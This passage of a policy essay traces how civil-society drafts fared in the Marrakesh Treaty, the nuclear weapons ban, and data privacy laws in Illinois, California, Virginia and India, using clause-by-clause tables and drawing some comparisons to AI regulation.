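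Meanwhile WIPO had set up a voluntary scheme for publishers to share files with trusted charities. The World Blind Union joined but suspended its participation in February 2011 because supporters of the scheme were presenting it as a substitute for a treaty. Campaigners also lobbied the treaty's two main opponents, the United States and the European Union. In Washington, they pointed out that the American government was opposing abroad an exception that had been in its own law since 1996. In Brussels, members of the European Parliament summoned the responsible commissioner for questioning and passed a resolution calling for a binding treaty.

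In June 2011 the United States, the European Union, Brazil and ten other governments submitted a joint text with only one disputed passage, though they still hadn't agreed whether it would be binding. The sponsors of the original draft were still involved in the drafting, but now worked alongside the draft's main opponents. WIPO's members didn't call a conference to conclude a treaty until December 2012.

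### Films and deaf people drop out

The joint text of 2011 still covered every kind of copyright work. According to Techdirt (2013), the United States proposed in June 2012 to exclude films and other audiovisual works, and a deal that December removed them as a condition of holding the conference. Deaf people lost their place as beneficiaries in the same period. In a campaigners' account published by HuffPost (2013), American officials told the World Blind Union that including audiovisual works would kill the treaty, and the union gave way.

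The final definition of a beneficiary draws more on the counter-proposals than on the 2008 draft. The phrase "perceptual or reading disability", which covers dyslexia, comes from the American text. The category of people who can't hold a book or focus their eyes follows the European text almost word for word. The treaty covers works in the form of text, musical notation and related illustrations, and an agreed statement adds audiobooks.

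Campaigners had expected the studios to support the treaty once it no longer covered films, but the studios lobbied harder in early 2013. Through a freedom of information request, KEI obtained 142 pages of emails between the industry and the American patent office, which led the country's delegation. In one, according to Mail & Guardian's *Hollywood lobbies US to weaken treaty to help the blind* (2013), the chief American negotiator asked whether an industry lawyer had views he could use against other countries' positions. That spring, a film lobbyist said it was "all about the precedent". By April, more than 80 passages in the text were disputed.

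### Commercial availability and the border

Publishers wanted the exception to apply only where no accessible edition was on sale at a reasonable price. Under that rule, a library in Canada would have had to know whether a particular audio edition was on sale in Kenya, at what price, and whether it worked on the reader's device, and could have been sued if it was wrong.

This was still unsettled when the conference opened in Marrakesh on 17 June 2013. New (2013) reported in *New Draft Text Issued By WIPO Negotiators For Visually Impaired Treaty* that the African Group had proposed treating a request from a charity as proof that the book wasn't on sale there. The European Union offered to state that the exporter had no duty to investigate. In the end the negotiators left the test out of the article on exports. Under the final text, published by WIPO, an approved library or charity can send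 an accessible copy to a similar body abroad or straight to a disabled reader, unless it has reason to know that someone else will use the copy.

The treaty kept the availability test as an option. A country that notifies WIPO may apply the test to its own exception and to imports. A country may also require charities to pay the publisher. Dreyling and Hackett, who write from the libraries' perspective, think the availability option would make an exception "almost unworkable" in practice.

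### The three-step test

Several copyright treaties allow an exception only if it meets three conditions, known as the three-step test. It must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A publisher could try to use the second condition to challenge any free copy of a book that it also sells as audio.

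The World Blind Union's draft dealt with this in one sentence, in which members agreed that the new treaty was consistent with the old ones. Its opponents wanted the treaty to require every exception made under it to pass the test. Campaigners preferred a general clause that left existing obligations unchanged. In February 2013 the negotiators spent a whole session on the issue and produced a 485-word article.

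The treaty contains both solutions. Article 1 is the general clause that campaigners wanted, and Article 11 quotes the test from three older agreements and requires members to comply with it where they are already bound. Article 11 mostly restates existing law, but it adds one restriction. A country outside those agreements can receive books but can't send them on to another country unless it accepts the test. The industry also failed to keep out the phrase "fair practices, dealings or uses", which lets countries rely on flexible doctrines such as fair use. The American State Department had told its embassies to oppose any mention of the phrase, but it appears in Article 10.

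### Digital locks and contracts

Digital locks, the software that prevents copying, can also stop a screen reader from reading an ebook aloud. The 2008 draft had a one-sentence clause giving readers a right to break these locks when necessary. By April 2013 the clause had grown to 234 words in two versions, with another 290 words of notes. The United States wanted relief only where someone had proved harm in a formal proceeding. The adopted article is a single 47-word sentence. It requires countries to ensure that their laws protecting digital locks don't prevent disabled readers from using the exception. It no longer expressly gives readers a right to break a lock, so a country could instead make publishers hand over a key, which would be slower for the reader.

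The draft would have voided any contract term that overrode the exception. The 2011 text only let countries address such terms, and the 2013 text had no clause on contracts. A licence that forbids conversion may therefore still bind a library, unless national law provides otherwise.

### How much of the draft is in the treaty

The core of the treaty's exception is close to the 2008 draft. Both texts let a non-profit body convert a work if it has lawful access, supplies only disabled readers, and "does not introduce changes other than those needed to make the work accessible". The only other text with that phrase in WIPO's 2011 comparison is the African Group's, which came later. The draft also defined an accessible format as one that lets a disabled person use a work "as flexibly and comfortably" as anyone else, which Attaway had dismissed as "an aspiration without practical meaning" for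 films. The treaty's version, "as feasibly and comfortably", looks very much like an edit of that phrase. However, the draft required countries to permit conversion on the conditions above, while the treaty requires an exception and offers those conditions as one way of providing it.

Both sides welcomed the result. Pescod (2013), in *What the Marrakesh treaty means for blind people*, called it "the treaty we sought" but warned that it wouldn't end the book famine on its own. KEI, which that spring had predicted deadlock or a "lousy treaty", had only "minor quibbles", according to Managing IP's *What WIPO's treaty for the blind means for IP*. The film studios and the American blind federation issued a joint statement of congratulation. The International Publishers Association's *Publishers welcome WIPO Marrakesh Treaty* (2013) also congratulated the delegates and said that all of WIPO's treaties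 contained balance and human rights, which somewhat plays down the novelty of this one.

Pescod's list from 2009 is a better guide to the result than comments from people who had just finished a long negotiation and had reasons to sound pleased. The treaty included the exceptions and cross-border transfer he wanted, and most of what he wanted on digital locks. The industry kept film out and got options that each country could use to narrow the exception. It failed to keep the treaty voluntary or to attach the availability test to exports. It also failed to limit membership to countries that had ratified WIPO's main copyright treaty, an idea Managing IP found in the released emails.

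The treaty took effect in September 2016 and covered 100 countries by October 2020. Some of the bargaining resumed as governments wrote the treaty into national law. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) cited a campaign group's report that Germany, lobbied by publishers, was pushing for compensation rights in the European Union's version. The directive adopted that year lets member states require limited payments. In most places, the optional restrictions seem to have mattered less than libraries feared. Helfer, Land and Okediji found that most states had stayed close to the treaty's text, so it worked as a template for national laws.

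The Marrakesh treaty is a better comparison for AI law than the landmine ban because its opponents were companies, but those companies stood to lose very little. Publishers had sold few books to blind readers, and the studios had no sales at risk once the treaty excluded film. A duty to hire an outside auditor or delay a product would directly cost an AI developer money, so a similar compromise would be harder to reach.

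### The nuclear convention and the nuclear ban

The Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy and two international networks, one of engineers and scientists and one of physicians, wrote the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. They did so after the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. The United Nations circulated the draft in 1997 at Costa Rica's request, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version in 2007. Circulation gave the text a document number, but no conference was meeting to negotiate on it.

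The drafters wanted to show that abolition was practical, so they set out how it would work, taking much of the structure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare their weapons and then destroy them in five phases over about fifteen years, first taking missiles off alert and later dismantling warheads and putting the nuclear material under international control. A new agency would carry out routine and surprise inspections. Citizens would have a duty to report violations, with legal protection if they did.

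Only the nuclear-armed states could declare the warheads, open the sites and dismantle the weapons, and they refused to negotiate. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where such talks would normally take place, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons launched in 2007 to seek a full convention, but in the early 2010s it and many other campaigners came to favour a simple ban that willing states could adopt by themselves, as they had with landmines. Supporters hoped that a ban would stigmatise the weapons and leave the details of disarmament until nuclear-armed states were ready to discuss them. A United Nations working group considered both a comprehensive convention and a ban in 2016, and most participating governments backed talks on a ban. The General Assembly then allowed about four weeks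 for the talks. Governments without nuclear weapons could hardly have agreed a schedule for dismantling other countries' warheads in that time, and they had no means of enforcing one.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons passed in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with every nuclear-armed state absent. Its list of prohibited acts resembles the model convention's, though any disarmament treaty would contain most of them. The ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons is slightly stronger evidence of the model convention's influence, because it was in the model convention but not in the first official draft of May 2017, and negotiators added it during the talks. But the court's opinion had also dealt with threats, so the model convention may not be the source.

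The treaty includes other parts of the model convention only in outline. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to a plan for destroying its weapons, overseen by a "competent international authority" that members are left to designate. Members may also add protocols on verified disarmament later. Until then, members without nuclear weapons must keep at least the inspections they already accept from the International Atomic Energy Agency. As critics point out, the treaty bans nuclear weapons without detailed procedures for eliminating them. The 1997 draft had such procedures, but no nuclear-armed state agreed to follow them. The treaty entered into force in 2021, and members agreed the next year that a nuclear-armed state joining it would have ten years to destroy its arsenal, with a possible extension of up to five years.

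The two campaigns differed partly in which governments had to act before their clauses could work. Any country could change its own copyright law, and each one that did made more books available to the others. The central clauses of the model nuclear weapons convention, however, could have no effect until the most reluctant governments signed.

### Clause by clause

The first table compares the World Blind Union's draft with the Marrakesh Treaty. The clauses for Pescod's main aims mostly survived, though the result looks poor if you simply count clauses.

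| Clause | Campaign's draft, 2008 | Adopted treaty, 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding treaty | Same | Kept |
| Non-profit copying | No permission needed | Same | Kept |
| Sending copies abroad | No permission needed | Same, for approved bodies | Kept |
| Who benefits | Anyone whose disability requires an accessible format | People who can't read print | Weakened |
| Works covered | All, including film | Text, notation, illustrations and audiobooks | Weakened |
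| Commercial availability | No test for non-profit copying | Countries may apply one | Weakened |
| Three-step test | Treaty declared consistent with older ones | Test restated, with a limit on re-export | Weakened |
| Digital locks | Right to break them when necessary | Locks must not defeat the exception | Weakened |
| Readers' privacy | Countries "shall protect" it | Countries "shall endeavor to protect" it | Weakened |
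| Copying by companies for profit | Allowed, usually with payment | Nothing | Dropped |
| Contracts | Conflicting terms void | Nothing | Dropped |

The second compares the model convention with the nuclear ban.

| Clause | Campaign's draft, 1997 and 2007 | Adopted treaty, 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | No development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer, use or threat of use | Same | Kept |
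| Destroying weapons | Five phases over about 15 years | Plan agreed with each state that joins | Weakened; ten-year limit added in 2022 |
| Verification | New agency with routine and surprise inspections | Existing inspections; authority for disarmament to be chosen later | Weakened |
| Reports by citizens | Duty to report violations, with protection | Nothing | Dropped |

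## 2008–2025: Data protection laws in Illinois, California and India

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, but a state legislature can pass a group's draft by majority vote and bind every company that does business there, which gives companies more reason to resist. In Illinois, a civil liberties group wrote a law on fingerprints and face scans that has cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. A property developer in California paid for a ballot initiative and withdrew it in exchange for a privacy law. Indian lawyers and researchers wrote three drafts between 2013 and 2018, and the government eventually passed a law that left out nearly everything they wanted to impose on the state.

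### Illinois: a law that passed without debate

Biometric data are body measurements that can identify a person, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. A California company called Pay By Touch let Illinois shoppers pay for groceries with a fingerprint, then went bankrupt. Court filings revealed that it planned to sell its fingerprint database along with its other assets, according to Claims Journal's *One State Stands Out in Restricting Corporate Use of Biometrics* (2021). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois responded with a bill, and says that it "wrote and lobbied for" the resulting law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008.

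The bill that Senator Terry Link filed that February is the best substitute for the group's own draft. As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) required written consent before anyone collected biometric data, banned its sale and set a schedule for destroying it. It covered government agencies as well as companies. Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" could sue for $1,000 if the breach was negligent and $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or their actual losses if those were higher.

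The filed bill also mistakenly used "and" to join its four grounds for disclosing biometric data, so a company would have needed the person's consent, a financial transaction, a duty under federal law and a warrant all at once. The adopted law uses "or", so any one of them is enough.

Most of the substantive changes protected institutions that already handled biometric data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008) shows that the Senate added exceptions for police, prisons and driver's licences, and delayed the rules for public agencies until 2011. The House then exempted banks and government contractors, and replaced all the rules on public agencies with a committee to study how government used biometrics. The committee had to report before 1 January 2009, and its members had to be in place four months before the report. The governor signed the law on 3 October 2008,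 so the committee could not have met this timetable.

No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. It passed the Senate 58–0 and the House 113–0. In *BIPA*, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog cites an account that House members asked no questions before voting. Companies probably saw little reason to oppose the bill. The firm that had prompted it was bankrupt, banks were exempt, and the technology was still "mostly the stuff of science fiction", as Capitol News Illinois' *Democratic leaders poised to revisit Biometric Information Privacy Act after court rulings* put it. The private right of action therefore passed with the same damages as in the filed bill.

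### What the right to sue did

For seven years the law had almost no visible effect. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) dates the first lawsuits to 2015, when a federal judge remarked that he knew of no court that had interpreted the law. The decisive case concerned Six Flags, an amusement park company that had taken a boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The company argued that he had suffered no injury. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the breach alone was enough to sue, because the law gave people control over their biometric data and the company had taken that control away. Ferrero cites an industry group's count of nine cases filed in 2018 and 134 in 2019.

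Most of the cases involved employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint, but the largest payments came from technology companies. Facebook paid $650 million over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that about 1.6 million people would receive at least $345 each, which leaves roughly $100 million for lawyers and costs. Google settled for $100 million, and TikTok's owner agreed to pay $92 million. Only one case has reached trial, and the parties settled it before final judgment.

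The law also changed how Clearview AI did business. The company had copied billions of photographs from social media to build a face recognition service. In May 2020, it cancelled its contracts with private clients in Illinois to avoid an injunction and damages. The ACLU sued anyway, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States.

Hartzog thinks only private lawsuits have deterred companies, because regulators have limited staff, face political pressure and seldom impose fines large enough to matter. Facebook's share price rose by 2% after federal regulators announced a $5 billion fine against it in 2019. Texas passed a law similar to Illinois's in 2009, but only its attorney general could enforce it. The law produced little litigation for over a decade, then in 2024 brought in $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, more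 than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. A determined official can evidently do as much as private plaintiffs against one large company. But Texas residents waited fifteen years for an official to do so, and the smaller firms that Illinois employees sued would probably not have been targets.

Industry groups complain that lawyers, who typically take 20% to 40% of a settlement, benefit most. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook, told The Record that Illinois residents had lost access to products such as doorbell cameras that recognise faces. Some residents would miss these cameras, but a law that requires consent before scanning someone's face is bound to cause problems for a device that scans visitors.

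### The 2024 amendment

Companies tried for years to get the law changed. In 2016, while Facebook was defending its case, a bill appeared just before a holiday weekend that would have removed scans of faces, eyes and hands from the law. The next day, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the ACLU chapter and other groups sent a joint letter opposing it, and the bill failed. Dozens of other attempts failed before 2024.

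The phrase "for each violation", which had been in the bill since February 2008, eventually led to the change. It set how a person could recover damages, but nobody had said what counted as a violation. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, had committed a new violation every time an employee scanned a finger. An employee who clocked in and out on 250 days in a year would have had 500 claims, worth $500,000 even at the lower rate. White Castle faced up to $17 billion in damages, about 25 times its annual revenue. The court admitted that the result could be absurd and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

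The amendment of August 2024 limits each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way, which cut the most White Castle could owe to between $10 million and $50 million. It also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature. Democratic leaders told Capitol News Illinois that they wanted to keep the law's restrictions while changing how liability added up, and many businesses opposed the amendment because it didn't go further. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed (Inside Privacy, 2026).

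The private right of action survived, and the 2024 limit arguably brought the damages closer to what legislators intended in 2008. Some of the exemptions have done more harm to the law's purpose. The filed bill had no exemption for health care, but the adopted law does, and in 2023 the court ruled that the exemption applied to nurses who had to scan their fingers to get medicines. Ferrero cites an estimate that this removed protection from 10% of the state's workforce.

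### California: how a ballot initiative works as a threat

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer with no background in technology policy, funded Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind California's privacy laws. He wrote the group's ballot initiative with Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA analyst, and Rick Arney, a friend who worked in finance. He spent about $3 million of his own money on it, mostly to gather signatures. The group counts as civil society, but few charities could have afforded the same campaign.

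In California, anyone can file a proposed law with the attorney general, who writes a title and summary. The proposal qualifies for the ballot if its supporters collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. In 2018 that meant about 366,000 signatures, and Mactaggart's group submitted 629,000. If a majority of voters approve the proposal, it becomes law without the governor's signature.

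Companies feared ballot initiatives partly because the resulting laws are hard to amend. California's legislature can't amend a law made by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. A company that loses in the legislature can ask for exemptions the next year, but Mactaggart's initiative would have required 70% of each house to approve them.

The companies also had to consider the cost and publicity of a campaign against the initiative. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast had each given $200,000 to a committee opposing it, and estimates of the industry's eventual spending ran to $100 million. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which would have made it awkward to advertise against a privacy measure that year. Facebook withdrew from the committee the next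 month.

In a hypothetical case, a company expects the initiative to cost it $500 million, thinks voters are 60% likely to pass it, and would pay $20 million toward the campaign against it. Fighting the initiative would then cost the company $320 million on average, so a milder law that costs it $100 million would save it $220 million. In a year without such an initiative, the company would have lobbied hard against the milder law.

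This bargain is possible because a 2014 California law lets the people who filed an initiative withdraw it until the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot. In 2018, certification was due on 28 June. On 21 June, the Associated Press (2018) reported that Mactaggart had agreed to withdraw his initiative if legislators and Governor Jerry Brown enacted a similar law by 28 June. Legislators replaced the contents of AB 375, a bill about broadband providers that had stalled the year before, with the compromise.

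A bill has to be public for 72 hours before a vote, according to Manatt's *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018), so members couldn't change the text in the last three days without missing the deadline. The leader of the Senate, Toni Atkins, described members as "truly between the biggest rock and the smallest hard space". Both houses passed the bill with no votes against, and Brown signed it less than two hours after the Assembly finished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). The California Secretary of State announced the initiative's withdrawal the same day in *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018).

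Industry can use this method too. Soft drink companies had qualified their own initiative for the same ballot. It would have made any local tax harder for cities to raise, and the companies withdrew it that week in return for a ban on new local taxes on sugary drinks until 2031. Several cities had been planning such taxes to improve public health, and their residents got nothing from the deal. Supporters of a measure on children and AI also turned to the California ballot in 2025.

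### The initiative and the Act

The legislature's version, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, gave consumers some rights that the initiative didn't include. They could ask a company to delete their data and could see the specific information it held, and companies needed permission to sell the data of anyone under 16. The act also covered more companies, because it lowered the revenue threshold from $50 million to $25 million. The law firm Hunton (2018) noted while the bill was pending that it expanded some of the initiative's disclosure requirements.

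The main loss was consumers' right to sue over any violation. Under the initiative, they could have claimed at least $1,000 each without proving harm. The Act lets them sue only over certain data breaches, for between $100 and $750 per incident. It left enforcement of everything else to the attorney general, who had to give a company 30 days to fix a problem before suing. If a company's opt-out button failed for a million Californians, the initiative would in theory have exposed it to claims of $1 billion, but under the Act it could repair the button within 30 days and owe nothing.

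The initiative would also have let whistleblowers bring cases and keep part of the penalty, but the Act dropped this provision. The Act kept consumers' right to stop companies from selling their data, but it lets companies vary the price or service for people who use that right if the difference reflects the value of the data. The initiative would have banned any such difference in treatment. Under the Act, consumers can learn only the categories of businesses that bought their data, although the attorney general's summary of the initiative said they would be able to learn to whom a company sold it.

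Lawyers for business were relieved. Manatt's *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* (2018) called the Act "a better, more workable option" than the initiative, and an article on JD Supra (2018) called the result a win for industry as well as consumers. Both described the initiative as "deeply flawed". These firms advise companies that would have had to comply with it, so their relief is better evidence of how much the companies had feared the initiative than of how well it was drafted.

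Mactaggart accepted a weaker law he was sure to get instead of holding out for a stronger one he might have won. He had no obvious way to match a $100 million campaign, and the Act included most of the rights in his draft. He also gave up the 70% rule, so the legislature could change the Act by an ordinary majority before it took effect in January 2020. Metaverse Law's *California Privacy Update* (2018) noted that the delay would give industry and lawmakers "some time to regroup and fine tune" it.

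### The fight over amendments, and a second initiative

The first amendments came within about two months. One of them delayed enforcement by the attorney general for up to six months after the Act took effect. IAPP (2018) described the amendments as technical and predicted a very long list of further changes, which Mactaggart and his colleagues had expected when they made the deal.

In 2019 business groups backed bills to narrow the definition of personal information and to exempt customer loyalty schemes. The first failed in a Senate committee and the second stalled, but employers did obtain a temporary exemption for data about their staff. Privacy advocates also tried to change the law, with a bill backed by the attorney general that would have let consumers sue over any violation. It failed in another Senate committee that May. The 2018 compromise therefore held up fairly well in its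 first year against changes sought by both industry and privacy advocates.

Mactaggart concluded that he couldn't defend the law in the legislature every year. In September 2019 he announced another initiative and accused some of the world's largest companies of trying to weaken the Act. This time he didn't withdraw the initiative in exchange for legislation, and voters approved it in November 2020 as Proposition 24, with 56% in favour.

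The initiative created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American regulator devoted to privacy, and guaranteed it $10 million a year. It let consumers correct their data and limit the use of sensitive details such as health and precise location, and it ended the automatic 30-day period for fixing violations. Its rule on amendments is less strict than the one Mactaggart gave up in 2018. The legislature can amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Legislators can therefore strengthen the law easily, but a company defending an exemption in court has to argue that the exemption is good for privacy.

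Other campaigners were divided over Proposition 24. The ACLU's California chapters opposed it because companies could still charge more to people who protected their data. Ross, who had helped write the first initiative, also campaigned against Proposition 24. Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media supported it, and EFF took no side. The right to sue was again contentious, because the initiative extended it only to breaches of email addresses with passwords. Large technology companies mostly stayed out of the campaign, which may mean they could accept a law that left enforcement to officials.

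The fines so far suggest they were right. The new agency's largest penalty by the autumn of 2025 was $1.35 million, against the retailer Tractor Supply. Facebook's settlement in Illinois, where individuals could sue, was about 480 times as large. The two cases differ in many ways besides the enforcement clause, including the number of people affected, but no penalty under the California Act has come close to the sums companies have paid in Illinois.

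### Virginia: a draft from the industry

After California passed a privacy law, technology companies could no longer expect other states to do nothing, so they had reason to offer legislatures their own draft laws. Virginia's bill appeared on 20 January 2021 and had passed both houses by 5 February, according to Inside Privacy. The governor approved the Virginia General Assembly's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2021) on 2 March.

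Press reports traced the early text of the Virginia bill to an Amazon lobbyist. The *Data Privacy Report* (2023) from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also says that an Amazon lobbyist drafted the bill, and that it became the industry's preferred template. EFF pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had both testified in favour of the bill, and that it followed a Washington State bill that large technology companies had supported for two years. The lobbyist may therefore have adapted an existing model bill instead of writing a new one.

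The Virginia law gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to refuse its sale. But it counts an exchange of data as a sale only if it is made for money. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Virginia Data Privacy Act Letter* (2022) praised the two legislators who carried the bill. In late February, after both houses had passed the bill, five consumer and privacy groups wrote to the governor asking for a veto or another year of debate, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Privacy Groups Urge Virginia Governor to Veto* (2021).

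Virginia doesn't require lobbyists to name the bills they work on, but some do. VPAP's *HB2307*, a page from a non-partisan group that tracks money in Virginia politics, lists 17 organisations that disclosed lobbying on the House version. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, JP Morgan Chase and Volkswagen, but no consumer or privacy group. Virginia has no statewide ballot initiative, so a campaigner there couldn't have threatened the companies with one.

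The Virginia case shows that companies can use outside drafting as well as civil society groups can. A company gave willing legislators a finished text, just as the ACLU had in Illinois, and quickly got a law. Lobbyists' wording also appeared in amendments to the European Union's data protection law. By 2025 twenty American states had general privacy laws, and Ferrero found that none gave individuals a right to sue as broad as the one in the Illinois biometric law.

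### India: three drafts from outside government

The Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, published a Privacy (Protection) Bill in 2013. It covered data protection and surveillance, and the group discussed it at a series of public meetings with industry bodies. The government had been working on its own privacy bill, but neither bill reached Parliament.

In 2017 the Indian government set up a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to draft a data protection law. A few weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that privacy was a fundamental right under the constitution. Campaigners worried about the committee because nearly all its members worked for the government or for organisations close to it. The Wire (2018) reported that 22 academics and activists had written to complain, and that attempts to add an independent expert had failed. The information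 technology ministry had also given the committee its own draft bill, which the committee might use as a base text. Campaigners had to compete with this draft without being able to read it, because the ministry hadn't published it.

Two civil society drafts appeared before the committee finished its work. Dvara Research, which studies finance for poorer households, wrote what MediaNama called a "skeletal legislative document". In June 2018 a group of lawyers and analysts led by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation, published the much broader Indian Privacy Code.

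The Code's most ambitious part dealt with state surveillance. SaveOurPrivacy's *Indian Privacy Code 2018* (2018), a summary by the campaign behind the Code, explains that officials would need written permission from a tribunal of serving High Court judges before intercepting anyone's communications. An order would last for 60 days unless the tribunal extended it. The authorities would normally have to tell the person they had watched and delete the data within 180 days of the order's end. Courts would refuse evidence from unauthorised surveillance, and mass surveillance would be illegal. Under the existing system, senior civil servants approve interceptions, and other officials review them.

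The Code would also have protected people who refused to identify themselves with biometrics. India had enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, an identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans, and many needed it to collect subsidised food. Under the Code, officials would have had to accept another form of identification and pay damages to anyone they turned away.

### From the Srikrishna bill to the 2023 Act

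The committee published its bill in July 2018. The bill and the Code shared many individual rights, including the rights to correct data and move it to another company. This is weak evidence that the Code influenced the bill, because the European Union's data protection law contained the same rights and an Indian expert committee had recommended several of them in 2012. According to MediaNama's comparison, the bill let people see only a summary of their data, while both civil society drafts offered a copy. The bill also created a single national authority, while the Code provided for a privacy commission in every state as well as a national one.

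The committee's bill covered part of what the Code proposed on surveillance. It allowed the state to process data for national security only under a law passed by Parliament, and only as far as necessary and proportionate, but it didn't create a tribunal. The Wire had noted that the committee's mandate covered only data protection, so the committee had no official equivalent of the Code's surveillance chapters that it could easily amend.

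The government then removed much of what the committee had included. Its 2019 bill let ministers exempt any agency by order. It also took the chief justice out of choosing the regulator and left the choice to senior civil servants. Srikrishna said the changes could turn India into an "Orwellian state". After a parliamentary committee spent two years on the bill, the government withdrew it in 2022 and started again with a much shorter text.

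In 2019 D. Ravikumar, an opposition member from Tamil Nadu, filed a version of the Code as a private member's bill (a bill from a legislator who isn't a minister). This put the text on the parliamentary record, but India's Parliament hasn't passed a private member's bill since 1970. Ravikumar could file the campaigners' bill, as Senator Link had done for the ACLU, but he couldn't deliver the votes to pass it.

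Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, six days after the government introduced it. Companies need consent to use personal data unless one of the Act's "legitimate uses" applies. They must also tell people about breaches that affect them, whereas the Srikrishna bill would have let the regulator decide whether people were told. The maximum penalty is 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million), 25 times the highest fine in the Code. But the money goes to the government, and the Act repealed an older provision that let victims of careless data handling claim compensation.

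The central government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as security or public order, with no requirement that the exemption be necessary or proportionate. It can also exempt start-ups from some duties, and for five years it may exempt any company or class of companies. The government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act. They serve for two years and can be reappointed, so a member who wants a second term has a reason to please the government when judging complaints against its departments.

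The Act also changed the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens request documents from public bodies. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it was unrelated to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without justification, unless a larger public interest required disclosure. The new wording exempts all personal information. The government says another section still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. Campaigners answer that officials can now refuse first and leave the citizen to argue for an exception, for instance when villagers ask for the names on a welfare payment list to check whether someone has stolen the money. The Code included a clause to prevent this, under which nothing in it could override the Right to Information Act.

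The government published draft rules in January 2025, received nearly 7,000 comments and issued the final version that November. The Board and the change to the Right to Information Act took effect at once, but companies' main duties were scheduled to begin 18 months later. Citizens can therefore lose access to public records about 18 months before they gain enforceable rights over their own data. A committee headed by the government's most senior civil servant recommends candidates to chair the Board. Officials hold three of the committee's five seats, and the government picks the other two members. The rules also let the government demand data from companies and forbid them from telling the people concerned.

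### Courts, a public vote and an appeal to ministers

The ACLU of Illinois had no special leverage over the legislature in 2008, but nobody opposed its bill. Its leverage came afterwards, through the courts, because the law gave residents the right to sue. Thousands of residents and their lawyers then had a financial reason to enforce it, and opponents had to persuade a legislature to take that right away from voters. An organisation that hopes to repeat this would need to get a right to sue passed before companies understand what it might cost them. That chance has probably gone for AI, because every large technology company has seen what happened in Illinois.

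California's ballot initiative worked even though companies were paying attention, because it would have been worse for them than the bill. But Mactaggart needed most of that pressure to get any law passed, and he had to give up the clause that would have let consumers enforce it. Ballot initiatives also cost millions of dollars and are available in only about half the American states. When the compromise later seemed at risk, Mactaggart could afford a second initiative. A charity that had spent its savings on the first campaign would have had to defend the Act by ordinary lobbying.

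The Indian campaigners could publish, persuade and find an ally in Parliament, but the government had a majority and lost nothing by ignoring them. The Supreme Court's ruling on privacy helped them by making some kind of data protection law hard to avoid, but it didn't dictate the clauses or set a deadline, and the government took six years. The clauses that campaigners cared about most would have limited the same government that decided whether to adopt them, a problem the model nuclear weapons convention also faced.

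The Srikrishna bill, written by a committee the government had chosen, also lost its safeguards on surveillance and the regulator's independence, so it would be unfair to blame the drafting.

### Clause by clause

In the Illinois table, the bill as filed in February 2008 counts as the group's draft, and the enacted law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* as signed that October.

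| Clause | Group's draft, February 2008 | Adopted law, October 2008 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written, before collection | Same | Kept; electronic signature allowed from 2024 |
| Sale of biometric data | Banned | Same | Kept |
| Data covered | Any lasting physical trait that identifies a person | Fixed list, with medical exclusions | Weakened |
| Government agencies | Covered, with exceptions for criminal cases | Not covered | Dropped |
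| Banks | Covered | Exempt | Dropped |
| Right to sue | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | Same | Kept |
| Damages | $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation | Same | Kept; one recovery per person from 2024 |

The second compares Mactaggart's initiative with the law that replaced it.

| Clause | Initiative, 2018 | California Act, 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million, or large-scale data sales | Revenue above $25 million, or large-scale data sales | Kept, and widened |
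| Stopping the sale of data | Consumers may refuse | Same | Kept |
| Who received the data | Consumers may find out | Categories of recipient only | Weakened |
| Equal treatment after refusing | Required | Differences allowed if they reflect the data's value | Weakened |
| Right to sue | Any violation, at least $1,000 | Certain data breaches, $100 to $750 | Weakened |
| Cases by whistleblowers | Allowed, with a share of the penalty | Nothing | Dropped |
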